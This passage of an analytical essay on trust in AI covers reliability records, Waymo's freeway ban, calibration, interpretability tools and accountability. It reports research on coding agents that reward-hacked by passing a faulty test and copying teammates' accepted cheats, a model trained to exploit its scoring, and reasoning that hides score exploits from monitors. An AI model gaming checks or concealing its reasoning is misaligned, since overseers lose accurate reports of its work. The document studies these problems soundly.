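or about 2 per cent. In 10,000 scans, the program makes 95 errors on the 9,500 ordinary ones and 100 errors on the 500 blurred ones. A physician who has heard that it is 98 per cent accurate will be far too confident about a blurred scan, where it is wrong one time in five. If she moves to a hospital where 30 per cent of scans are blurred, the same program will have an overall error rate of 6.7 per cent.

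She can see which scans are blurred, so she can check them all. A group that the program does badly on is harder to deal with if nobody has thought to look for it. The program can have a clean record even if there is such a group. If the group makes up 5 per cent of 24,000 cases, the record includes only 1,200 cases from it, and the upper bound on the error rate is one in 400 for that group, compared with one in 8,000 for all cases.

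The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, compared 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same four cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower overall. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher. The Austin result may be chance because the sample was small, but a resident of San Francisco would still be wrong to expect the overall reduction of 68 per cent.

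### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American cities by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82 per cent, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. This implies roughly 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, September 2026) reports even greater differences for pedestrians and cyclists. These numbers are too large for luck to be a plausible explanation.

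Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) adds that another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then paused it in all five, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

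The ban is consistent with the safety figures. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, even if it endangers the people working there. The figures also come mainly from surface streets. For its results up to March 2026, Waymo compared its cars with human benchmarks for those streets, and this comparison is poor evidence of how the cars will behave at a freeway closure.

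The closure also shows why it matters whether failures are independent. If three human drivers enter a closed road, each has made a mistake that most other drivers would not have made. If three cars running the same software enter it, the cause may be a single software fault, and any other car in the fleet may do the same in that situation. A regulator therefore has reason to react more strongly to the cars than to the drivers.

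According to KQED, Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the department had then imposed restrictions and corrective actions. When the cars drove into construction zones again in November, the department had less reason to expect the company's next correction to work. It now requires Waymo to show that a correction works before the cars can return.

The ban might cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, even with the closures included. Showing this would take a record of freeway driving, not an average over city streets. Lifting the ban on these grounds would also mean weighing the safety of passengers against that of construction workers, who get no benefit from the ride. Banning the cars from freeways while letting them continue on streets roughly follows from Kearns's idea of contextual trust.

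### Agents that broke a rule after seeing it broken

Even a small change in conditions can alter how a software agent behaves, and it may not be obvious beforehand which change will. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code that merely produced the answer the faulty test expected. An agent that followed the instructions could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault.

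When agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. Vaid then kept the model and the rule the same but gave agents access to a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. A company that had tested its agents one at a time would have seen a fairly good record, but would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a team where a cheat had been accepted.

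Much smaller changes also had large effects. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated when the sentence was missing and the file was empty. In another, a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and also that a teammate's cheat shows them code that works. The second explanation would explain why rejection gave so little protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat copied it.

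The effect could carry over to a new problem. When agents moved on to another problem in the same conversation, with an empty file, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The assumption of an unchanged system is therefore harder to satisfy than it sounds, because earlier events in the conversation changed the model's behaviour even though its internal settings stayed fixed.

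Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This record is much better than that of the OpenAI models, but the bound of 3/n still allows a cheating rate of up to about 3.6 per cent in the same conditions. The 84 cases may also not be fully independent, since Vaid usually reached that number by running 14 problems six times each. If the model's behaviour depended mainly on the problem, the effective number of cases would be closer to 14, and the bound would rise to about 20 per cent.

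Vaid's experiments show that a good record from agents working alone is not enough to justify the same expectation of agents that can see each other's work. They do not show how often cheating would start in an ordinary company, because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

### Whether communicating reliability is enough

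When reliability varies so much from case to case, it would help for a machine to report how reliable it is in each one. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that a machine that did this well would not need to be morally trustworthy. They limit the argument to machine-learning systems trained on data with known right answers.

Dorsch and Deroy's main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide whether to investigate a report of mistreatment. Its score predicts how likely the authorities are to become involved with the family in the long term. A high enough score makes an investigation mandatory; otherwise, a staff member called a screener decides. The screener and the family are vulnerable because the score may be wrong. Dorsch and Deroy argue that this vulnerability would disappear if the screener relied on the score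 whenever it was right and departed from it whenever it was wrong.

They then ask whether a moral sense would help the tool achieve this. Even if a perfectly moral human replaced it, the screener would still not know whether that person's assessment of a family was correct, because good people can be bad at predicting harm. She needs a second number that shows how reliable the tool's score is, preferably with an explanation. A score of 18 out of 20 means something different at 80 per cent confidence than at 20 per cent.

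Dorsch and Deroy think that moral trust, or trust in someone's character, can make up for missing evidence of their skill. You may let your partner cut your hair even if they have never cut hair before, because you know they will be careful. Dorsch and Deroy think that such evidence need not be missing for systems whose tasks have known right answers, because developers can measure how well these systems perform.

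The argument is convincing about what a moral sense would fail to provide, but Dorsch and Deroy choose a poor example of a reliability score. They recommend the F1-score, which they say is also known as model confidence. It combines the proportion of a program's positive results that are correct with the proportion of real positives that it finds. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the F1-score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.72. But this figure describes a whole set of cases, so it would be the same for every family and the screener could not use it to decide which scores to doubt. Dorsch and Deroy also mention programs that estimate a probability for each case, and their proposal works much better with those.

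The outcome used to check a system's predictions may also differ from what its users want to know. The Allegheny tool predicts whether the authorities will become involved, not whether someone is harming the child. If the authorities investigate some neighbourhoods more readily than others, the tool could predict their involvement very accurately and still mislead a screener about the danger to a child.

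### Calibration of stated confidence

A program's stated confidence is well calibrated if the program is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it gives a confidence of 90 per cent. Calibration is necessary for the screener's purposes but not sufficient. In the example with blurred scans, a program that gave a confidence of 98 per cent for every scan would be well calibrated overall, but it would not help the physician choose which scans to check. A program that gave 99 per cent for ordinary scans and 80 per cent for blurred ones would be equally well calibrated and far more useful.

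Dorsch and Deroy cite two experiments in support of their proposal. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that seeing confidence scores helped people adjust how far they relied on an AI system. In 2022, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the scores influenced whether people believed the system's predictions. Both results concern how people use the scores, so they cannot show that the general-purpose models of 2026 give accurate ones. If a model's confidence scores are too high, people who take them seriously will rely on it too much.

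Calibration can be especially hard to establish where errors are serious. Suppose a program reports 99.9875 per cent confidence in a reading, which amounts to an error rate of one in 8,000. To test that claim, the hospital would need about 24,000 correct readings reported with at least that much confidence. A stated probability can help the physician identify the doubtful cases, but for the others she still depends on the same long record.

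More recent evidence also gives reason to test calibration under the conditions of actual use. In the most serious of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5's judgement of the evidence depended heavily on what had come before. This was not a measurement of calibration, but if a model's stated confidence also depends on what came before, a test with isolated questions will not show how far to trust that confidence in the middle of a long task.

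Vaid's experiments show that a reliability score can also measure the wrong thing. The automatic check accepted code that passed the faulty test, which agents could pass only by cheating. A score based on how often the check accepted an agent's work would therefore have rated the agents that cheated above those that didn't. It would have accurately predicted whether the check would accept the code, but it would have been very misleading about whether the code was correct.

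Dorsch and Deroy could reply that keeping a rule is also a competence, and that developers should measure it directly. This is right, and it requires no moral sense in the agent. But developers would have to test agents both alone and in teams, with different contents in the shared file, and they could still miss the condition that mattered. People often fill a gap like this with a new colleague by relying on her character, expecting someone who is honest alone to be honest in a group. Nobody could have relied on that expectation for the agents in Vaid's study that rarely cheated alone.

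## What interpretability adds to a record of reliability

Someone who expects an honest colleague to stay honest in a team has some idea of why she behaved well before. Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a system produces its outputs, might provide a similar explanation for a machine's past performance. If the hospital knew that the scan-reading program recognises tumours by their shape and density rather than by a mark that one scanner prints, it would have a reason to expect the program to read another scanner's images well. If the program missed a tumour, engineers could look for the cause without waiting for more misses.

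*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medical machine learning is harmful insofar as it keeps people from ensuring that a model will work elsewhere, or from making good decisions with its help. Computational reliabilism, the rival approach, leaves the system opaque. But as Beisbart notes, even computer scientists struggle to understand why some models perform so well on new data, so a good record often comes with no explanation of why it should continue.

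A calculation with invented figures shows what an explanation could be worth. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the program depends on the scanner's mark. If it does, it will miss 30 per cent of tumours at a second hospital, where the scanner prints nothing. If it doesn't, it will miss 0.1 per cent. The expected share of missed tumours at the second hospital is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0309,

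or about 3 per cent. Another 24,000 correct readings at the first hospital would not change this. Now suppose engineers inspect the program with a method that detects this kind of dependence 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the program depends on the mark falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or 2.2 per cent, and the expected share of missed tumours falls to about 0.75 per cent.

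A trial at the second hospital would be better still. A program that depended on the mark would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding all the tumours in 20 scans from that hospital's archive. Inspection is therefore most useful when nobody can run such a trial, because the new conditions have not arisen yet or nobody knows which conditions matter.

### Creel's three forms of transparency

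In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) distinguishes three meanings of "understanding how a system works." She considers only the opacity that skilled people face even with full access to a system, and leaves aside opacity caused by companies' secrecy or users' lack of training. The scanner example in the table is not hers.

| Form of transparency | What someone knows | A fault it could reveal |
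|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which rules turn inputs into outputs | The program treats a scanner's mark as a sign of cancer |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | Two cosmology packages calculate the same quantity differently because of coding errors |
| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays have corrupted the data from a telescope carried by a balloon |

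Each form can occur without the others. With access to a small neural network's settings, an engineer could trace how every artificial neuron responds to an image and so predict the classification. She might still not know why the network classified the image as it did, or how much each neuron contributed. Conversely, mathematicians understood the algorithm and code behind Appel and Haken's computer proof that four colours are enough for any map, but the run was too long for anyone to check by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that people can trust such a run unless they find a reason to doubt it.

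Creel's best example of a fault that a good record would hide comes from a network that Google engineers trained to recognise objects in photographs. To find out which features it used to recognise dumbbells, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly altered it to make the network more likely to classify it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms attached, presumably because most of the training photographs showed someone lifting the weight. Creel thinks the engineers would probably not have discovered the network's reliance on arms from its successes, since it does well as long as the arms are there.

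Whether this was a fault depends on what the network was for. If it were only ever given pictures of dumbbells in someone's hand, its reliance on arms would do no harm. The engineers treated it as a fault because they expected the network to recognise a dumbbell on the floor. Even a good diagnosis may not allow a precise repair. Creel says that in cases like this researchers usually retrain the network, perhaps with pictures of dumbbells without arms, because it is hard to find the group of neurons that needs changing.

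The person who needs an explanation may be unable to use it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) distinguishes what information reaches people in a given role from whether they can understand it. A list of neuron activations that might help an engineer would be useless to a physician.

### Mr X and his capital gains

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, offer a way to find out which inputs affected a decision. An analyst first chooses a quantity of interest, such as the chance that a program classifies a certain person as having a low income. She then replaces one of the inputs with values drawn at random from the population, leaves the others alone, and sees how much the quantity changes:

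influence of input i = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

Here Q is the quantity of interest, X is the original set of inputs, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same set with input i replaced by a random value.

Datta and colleagues replace an input's values with random ones to distinguish inputs that a program uses from inputs that are merely correlated with its decisions. Their method can show whether a removals firm hires by strength, but not whether it should. Suppose the firm's program approves 20 per cent of women. If replacing gender with random values leaves that figure unchanged, but doing the same for lifting ability raises it substantially, the program is selecting by strength, even though gender and hiring are strongly correlated.

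Changing one input at a time can miss the joint effects of several inputs. Suppose a program classifies a man as low-income if he is unmarried *or* left school early, and both are true of him. Changing either input alone makes no difference, because the other is enough to classify him as low-income. If half the population is married, half stayed at school, and the two are unrelated, replacing both inputs with values drawn at random from the population changes the classification a quarter of the time. Datta and colleagues divide such joint effects among the inputs with the Shapley value, which averages what each input adds over every order in which the analyst could change them. Here an input adds 0 when it is changed first and 0.25 when it is changed second, so each has an influence of 0.125.

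They tried the method on a program they had trained on American census data to predict people's incomes. Nobody used it for real decisions. One person in the data, whom they call Mr X, was a 23-year-old from Vietnam who had never married, had left school after the 11th grade and worked in craft and repair. He had capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes, but the program predicted a low income for him. He might well have suspected that this was because of his ethnicity or country of origin. The analysis found that the most influential inputs were his marital status, his position in the household and his education.

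More troublingly, a second program, trained to predict arrests, picked out another man, Mr Z, although he had no history of smoking or drug use, both strong indicators of arrest in the data. Race, age and gender influenced this decision most. A record of correct predictions would not have shown this, and an overseer might reasonably reject the program however good its record.

The method may find that an input has little influence of its own even when other inputs act as proxies for it. In the income data, marital status contributed more than sex did to the difference between how the program classified men and women. Mr X's report therefore does not rule out that his education or household position acted as a proxy for his background. Datta and colleagues provide a separate measure of differences between groups, which could help answer that question.

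Durán and Pozzi discuss the method as a way of inspecting a black box, but it requires only control of the inputs and a view of the outputs, not access to the system's internals. In Creel's terms, it therefore provides a small amount of functional transparency. It also needs inputs that mean something to people, which is why Datta and colleagues leave images aside. For example, a physician would learn nothing from the effect of replacing one pixel of a chest scan with a random shade of grey.

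### Whether the explaining tool needs explaining

Durán and Pozzi raise what they call the transparency regress. People often explain an AI system with a second, simpler program, but that program may be biased, leave out something important, or favour whoever paid for it. If only a third program can explain the second, the same doubts apply to the third. The regress can end with a program simple enough for people to examine directly, but they think a long chain of explainers would make the exercise useless. Each explainer would also have to preserve the justification that the next one provides, or people would have to accept one of them on faith.

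The chain can be short for Quantitative Input Influence, because its definition fits on one line and its sampling error has a known limit. With 37,000 samples, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that an estimate is off by more than 0.01. A bank could still choose to report a quantity that makes it look good, as Durán and Pozzi fear, but a regulator with access to the bank's program could rerun the analysis with a different one.

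People can also test an explanation tool on a case where they already know the answer. Datta and colleagues assigned postcodes at random to the people in their data, then made a fraction of the postcodes discriminatory, so that everyone in the protected group who lived there automatically got a negative decision. As they raised the fraction, the measured influence of gender rose almost in proportion. This is evidence that the tool detects discrimination when it is present, and it doesn't rely on another explanation tool.

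Such tests do not always go well. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular methods, including SHAP, which also uses Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a neural network will behave. Methods designed for a particular task did much better. Oh concludes that explanations can be approximate and still useful, as long as researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them. He limits this defence to models that scientists train for prediction and research, and excludes generative ones.

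If this is right, the regress ends in a record of the tool's own successes and failures, which is the kind of evidence that reliabilists recommend. *Transparent AI* (2021), a reply to Durán and Jongsma, likewise objects that they undervalue some transparency methods. Reliabilists have a reason to use the tool even if they could test the original program directly, because a tool with a good record on many programs can provide evidence about a program that has no record yet in the conditions that matter.

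*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that any scientific inference from observed cases to new ones may turn out wrong, even when people make it without AI, so demanding full transparency from AI before trusting its outputs may be an unusually strict standard. This is a reason not to require complete understanding, but it does not show how much understanding is enough when a mistake can kill a patient.

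### Seeing how an answer arose

Durán and Pozzi object that even a faithful account of how a program reached its output doesn't show that the output is correct. A dermatologist may learn that a program classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across, but many harmless moles also have these features. The same objection applies to their own claim that Mr X's report justifies believing that the result has scientific value. The report shows what information the program used, but not whether Mr X really had a low income.

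The objection is correct, but explanations can provide evidence against an output more easily than for it. If the physician learns that the program reported no tumour because the corner of the scan had no mark, she should ignore the reading at once, even if it is right. Learning that the program examined the correct part of the lung gives her weaker support for the reading, since it may have examined that part badly. It also gives her some reason to expect the program to keep succeeding at other hospitals, because lungs vary less between hospitals than scanners do.

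Explanations can also fail to describe the process at all. LIME, a tool that Creel discusses, explains a diagnosis by fitting a simple model to a program's behaviour on cases close to the patient's. It might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu, when the program may have weighed thousands of small factors and never used such a list. Creel still counts this as a form of transparency, because the list accurately describes how the program behaves on similar cases. But a doctor would be mistaken to take the list for the steps the program followed.

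### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation should make people follow a system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people advice of known accuracy, with or without explanations, and recording whether they follow it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive and to answer law school admissions test questions, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI did alone, but explaining the AI's recommendations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. If an AI system is more accurate than its users, such explanations can raise their accuracy, but so would telling them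 to always follow the system.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants could see how much weight the model gave each feature. Those who saw the weights in the two-feature model were better at predicting the model's estimates. However, they did not follow those estimates more closely when doing so would have helped them, and they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

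Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73 per cent of the time. They then received predictions from either a standard model or a deliberately biased one, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

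| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The explanations should have exposed the biased model, because they highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. With them, the clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points lost, and that difference could have been chance. The clinicians might have done better with training, since most had not known AI models could be biased in this way. But a hospital could not have relied on the highlighted images alone to protect its patients.

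Some results are encouraging. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people who had to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. This fits the earlier calculation about when a check is worth making, since a good explanation makes a check easier or more likely to catch an error. A highlighted patch on an X-ray does little of either, because the physician still has to interpret the patch.

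More recent work on language models supports this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources let readers check something outside the model, which a fluent explanation does not. This also suggests a problem with better, more fluent models, which may produce fewer of the contradictions that make readers cautious.

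Findings on trust as an attitude are also mixed. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022) found in their review that explanations do not always increase trust, for instance when they contain too much information or the wrong kind. They also point out that every explanation leaves out details, some of which people may need to judge how far to rely on the system.

### Reading the inside of a language model

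The general-purpose models that patients and physicians now consult have no short list of inputs like Mr X's. Researchers have tried to read their internal activity directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. They built a more readable approximation of it from "features", units that tend to become active for one recognisable idea, and mapped how the active features affected each other as the model answered a single prompt.

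When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it output "Austin". To check that this wasn't a coincidence, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model output "Sacramento". This experiment is also a good answer to the regress, because it tests the map against the model's behavior.

The maps gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the maps captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. The one-quarter figure does not measure how much of the model's behaviour anyone understood, because the researchers chose the prompts and people ask language models about far more than a researcher could trace by hand.

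Examining a model's internal workings can help people find a cause of its behavior that conversation does not reveal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training. Four teams that had not been told this tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. Because the successful teams could also search the training data, the result does not show how much interpretability contributed. Someone who agrees with Starke and colleagues that interpretability can provide evidence of a system's intentions might still welcome it.

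The tools Anthropic used in 2026 to investigate its models' attacks on real organisations covered hundreds of actions, much more than a prompt of a few dozen words, but the company regarded their output as weak evidence. The amount of behaviour these methods could cover had grown faster than anyone's ability to check the results.

### How far written reasoning can be believed

The reasoning that many language models write out before they answer might mislead readers about how the models work, even though it seems a much easier way to understand them. Lindsey and colleagues found a small example of this risk. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one path that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

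Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought a certain answer was correct. If a model changed to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. In another test, models learned to exploit errors in their scoring on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings the exploit appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

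A physician might easily give a model a similar hint. If she types that she suspects pneumonia and the model agrees, its reasoning may cite the patient's fever and cough even though her remark decided the answer. She would then count her suspicion twice, once as her own judgement and once as the model's.

These figures come from models of early 2025 and from questions that the models could often answer without writing much down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore reveal a long plan more reliably than a small influence on one answer. But Anthropic's 2026 investigation used a long task, and the rate at which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real poorly predicted the rate at which it attacked.

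Written records are still useful for finding out where something went wrong. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports interviews with people who build systems in which several language models work together. One interviewee said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when things don't go as expected, and another valued step-by-step traces because they help people find where in a conversation a problem arose. A trace of which model sent which message is fairly solid evidence, but the reasons a model gives in its messages need the same testing as any other explanation.

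### Whether full transparency would replace trust

The philosopher Karoline Reinhardt argues that transparency, which is often promoted as a way to build trust, instead "decreases the need for trust by decreasing uncertainty". Barrett-Taylor and Byrne quote her claim in *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, a paper about military uses of AI. If trust involves accepting vulnerability to something one cannot be sure of, Reinhardt's point is hard to deny. A physician who could see for herself that a reading was right would not need to trust the program that produced it.

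Barrett-Taylor and Byrne answer that an AI system includes the people around it as well as the software. They compare it to a parachute, which a jumper relies on because she trusts the people who made, maintained and packed it. Understanding the whole system would show her whom she is trusting, so transparency would make that trust possible instead of removing the need for it.

Reinhardt could reply that a jumper who inspected and repacked her own parachute would no longer need to trust the packer. This is true, but few jumpers could do it well, and they would still have to trust whoever had tested the fabric. The reply is also weaker for diagnosis, because a physician who knew every rule in the scan-reading program could predict exactly what it would report about a shadow on a lung without knowing whether the shadow was cancer.

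In practice she has much less than that, perhaps a highlighted patch on the scan or a paragraph of reasons. She has neither the time nor the skill to test whether the explanation reflects what the program did, so she relies on the people who built the explanation tool and on whoever checked that it still worked after the last update.

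## What high-stakes organisations need besides reliability and interpretability

Suppose the people who built and checked the explanation tool did their work well. The scan-reading program makes one error in 8,000 scans, engineers understand how it reads an image, and trials at other hospitals confirm both. Could the hospital still be wrong to depend on the program?

A hospital could have a reliable, interpretable program and still face problems that neither a better record nor a better explanation would fix. It might be using the program for an improper purpose, or nobody might answer for the results. Patients might have no way to contest a result, the supplier might be able to change the program, or staff might stop checking it. An objection that would disappear if the program became more accurate does not belong on this list, because it is an objection to the program's reliability.

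### An improper purpose

Durán and Pozzi apply something like this test to Wu and Zhang's network, which sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They would call the network reliable because of its reported accuracy, but they deny that anyone can trust its outputs. A judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their nose would violate that person's right to due process and might send an innocent person to prison.

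The danger to innocent people does not pass the test, because a more accurate network would reduce it. Suppose the network never made a mistake, so every face it labelled criminal belonged to someone with a conviction. The judge would still learn nothing about whether this defendant robbed this shop. If the network could predict future crimes perfectly, a judge who used it for sentencing would punish people for crimes they had not yet committed. Knowing how it made its predictions, for example by measuring the distance between people's eyes, would not make this fairer.

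The objection is to how the network is used, and it would apply equally to a human expert who could read criminality in faces, so it does not depend on the network's lack of a conscience. Durán's definition of reliability does not cover the objection either, because it requires an output to be adequate for the purpose at hand but takes that purpose as given. A proper purpose can also change without anyone altering the software, as in Nickel's example of managers who use a clinical risk score to compare doctors. Somebody in the hospital has to decide what the program is for and notice when people start using it for something else.

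### No one answerable

Scientists often depend on results they cannot check. A biologist in a large research group may not know enough statistics to test a colleague's analysis, so she has to trust that he did not invent data or cut corners. She also has to trust his judgement on, for example, how much evidence is enough to call a chemical safe. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds wide agreement among philosophers that science cannot work without this kind of trust, and that only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this way.

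People who cross a bridge rely on the bridge and trust its engineers, and a scientist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who do. Koskinen argues that scientists cannot trust anyone in this way when they use machine learning, because the computations are too fast and complex for anyone to follow, including the developers. She describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. It was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Koskinen thinks that if nobody fully understands a classifier, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it, and scientists who use it are relying on it blindly.

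Zerilli and colleagues objected, in a discussion of automated decisions, that human minds are opaque too. Koskinen replies that scientists do not accept the workings of a colleague's mind as a justification. Scientists have to defend an idea with evidence that others can examine, however they came by it. A classifier's output may have no such independent defence.

Her argument depends on opacity, which the test removes. If engineers understood the scan-reading program as well as they understand a bridge, they could answer for it in the same way. But they might not, since a company could understand its product perfectly and still sell it under a contract that made the hospital liable for every error.

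Koskinen may also ask for more understanding than responsibility requires. A hospital director is responsible for operations she could not perform herself. She needs to know the risks well enough to decide whether to accept them, and she needs the power to stop the operations. By that standard, a company could take responsibility for a program it had tested thoroughly but only partly understood, provided it was open about what it did not know.

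Barrett-Taylor and Byrne apply a similar division between reliance and trust to armed forces. Their parachutist relies on the canopy but trusts the people who packed it. They remark that "disappointment" seems a strange word for a fatal failure, and that one could see it as a betrayal. But the severity of the harm does not make it a betrayal, since a falling rock can also kill. A careless packer betrays the parachutist, but nobody does if the fabric had a flaw that no inspection could have found. The United States Army gives its packers a strong reason to be careful by requiring them to be ready to jump with any parachute they have packed. Few software developers have to risk their lives on their own work.

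Barrett-Taylor and Byrne criticise research that lists the factors affecting trust, such as a user's experience or a system's transparency, so that organisations can adjust them to increase trust. This approach treats a soldier's distrust as an obstacle, when he may have a good reason for it. They propose to map the software, people and institutions behind a military system, and then ask its users which parts they trust and which they merely rely on. They planned case studies in British defence but had no results yet, so nobody knows whether such maps would lead to better decisions. The information could still be useful. Engineers may be able to help if a soldier distrusts a targeting system because he has seen it mistake a lorry for a tank, but they can do much less if he distrusts the officers who decide where to use it.

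### No way to contest a result

Many American doctors use NarxCare, a program that scores how likely a patient is to misuse painkillers. Maia Szalavitz's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes a woman with endometriosis whose gynaecologist stopped treating her because of a NarxCare report. The likely explanation was that her records included drugs a vet had prescribed for her dogs.

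Even if the program had been accurate for almost everyone and its makers had known exactly how it worked, the gynaecologist would still not have known about the dogs. The patient could have explained, but Durán and Pozzi point out that such a score also affects how far a doctor believes a patient. A high score therefore weakens the evidence that could correct it. The patient needed to reach someone who would look at the prescriptions before deciding whether to believe her.

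Rebecca Wexler reported a similar problem in 2017. Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after a program called COMPAS rated him high risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers prison staff had entered. The company understood its program but kept the method secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had affected his score.

Appeals may matter for reasons other than reducing errors. Suppose a parole board found that hearings made its decisions slightly less accurate, because some dangerous prisoners persuaded the board to release them. Many people would still think that a prisoner was entitled to a hearing before the board kept him locked up. Reducing errors is nearly the whole reason for letting a patient challenge the reading of a scan, because the patient wants a correct reading and a second radiologist can provide it.

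### A supplier who can change the system

Retesting a system after each update shows whether it still works, but not who should control the updates or the terms of use. The Pentagon and Anthropic disputed that control in court in 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. Secretary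 of War Pete Hegseth answered that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

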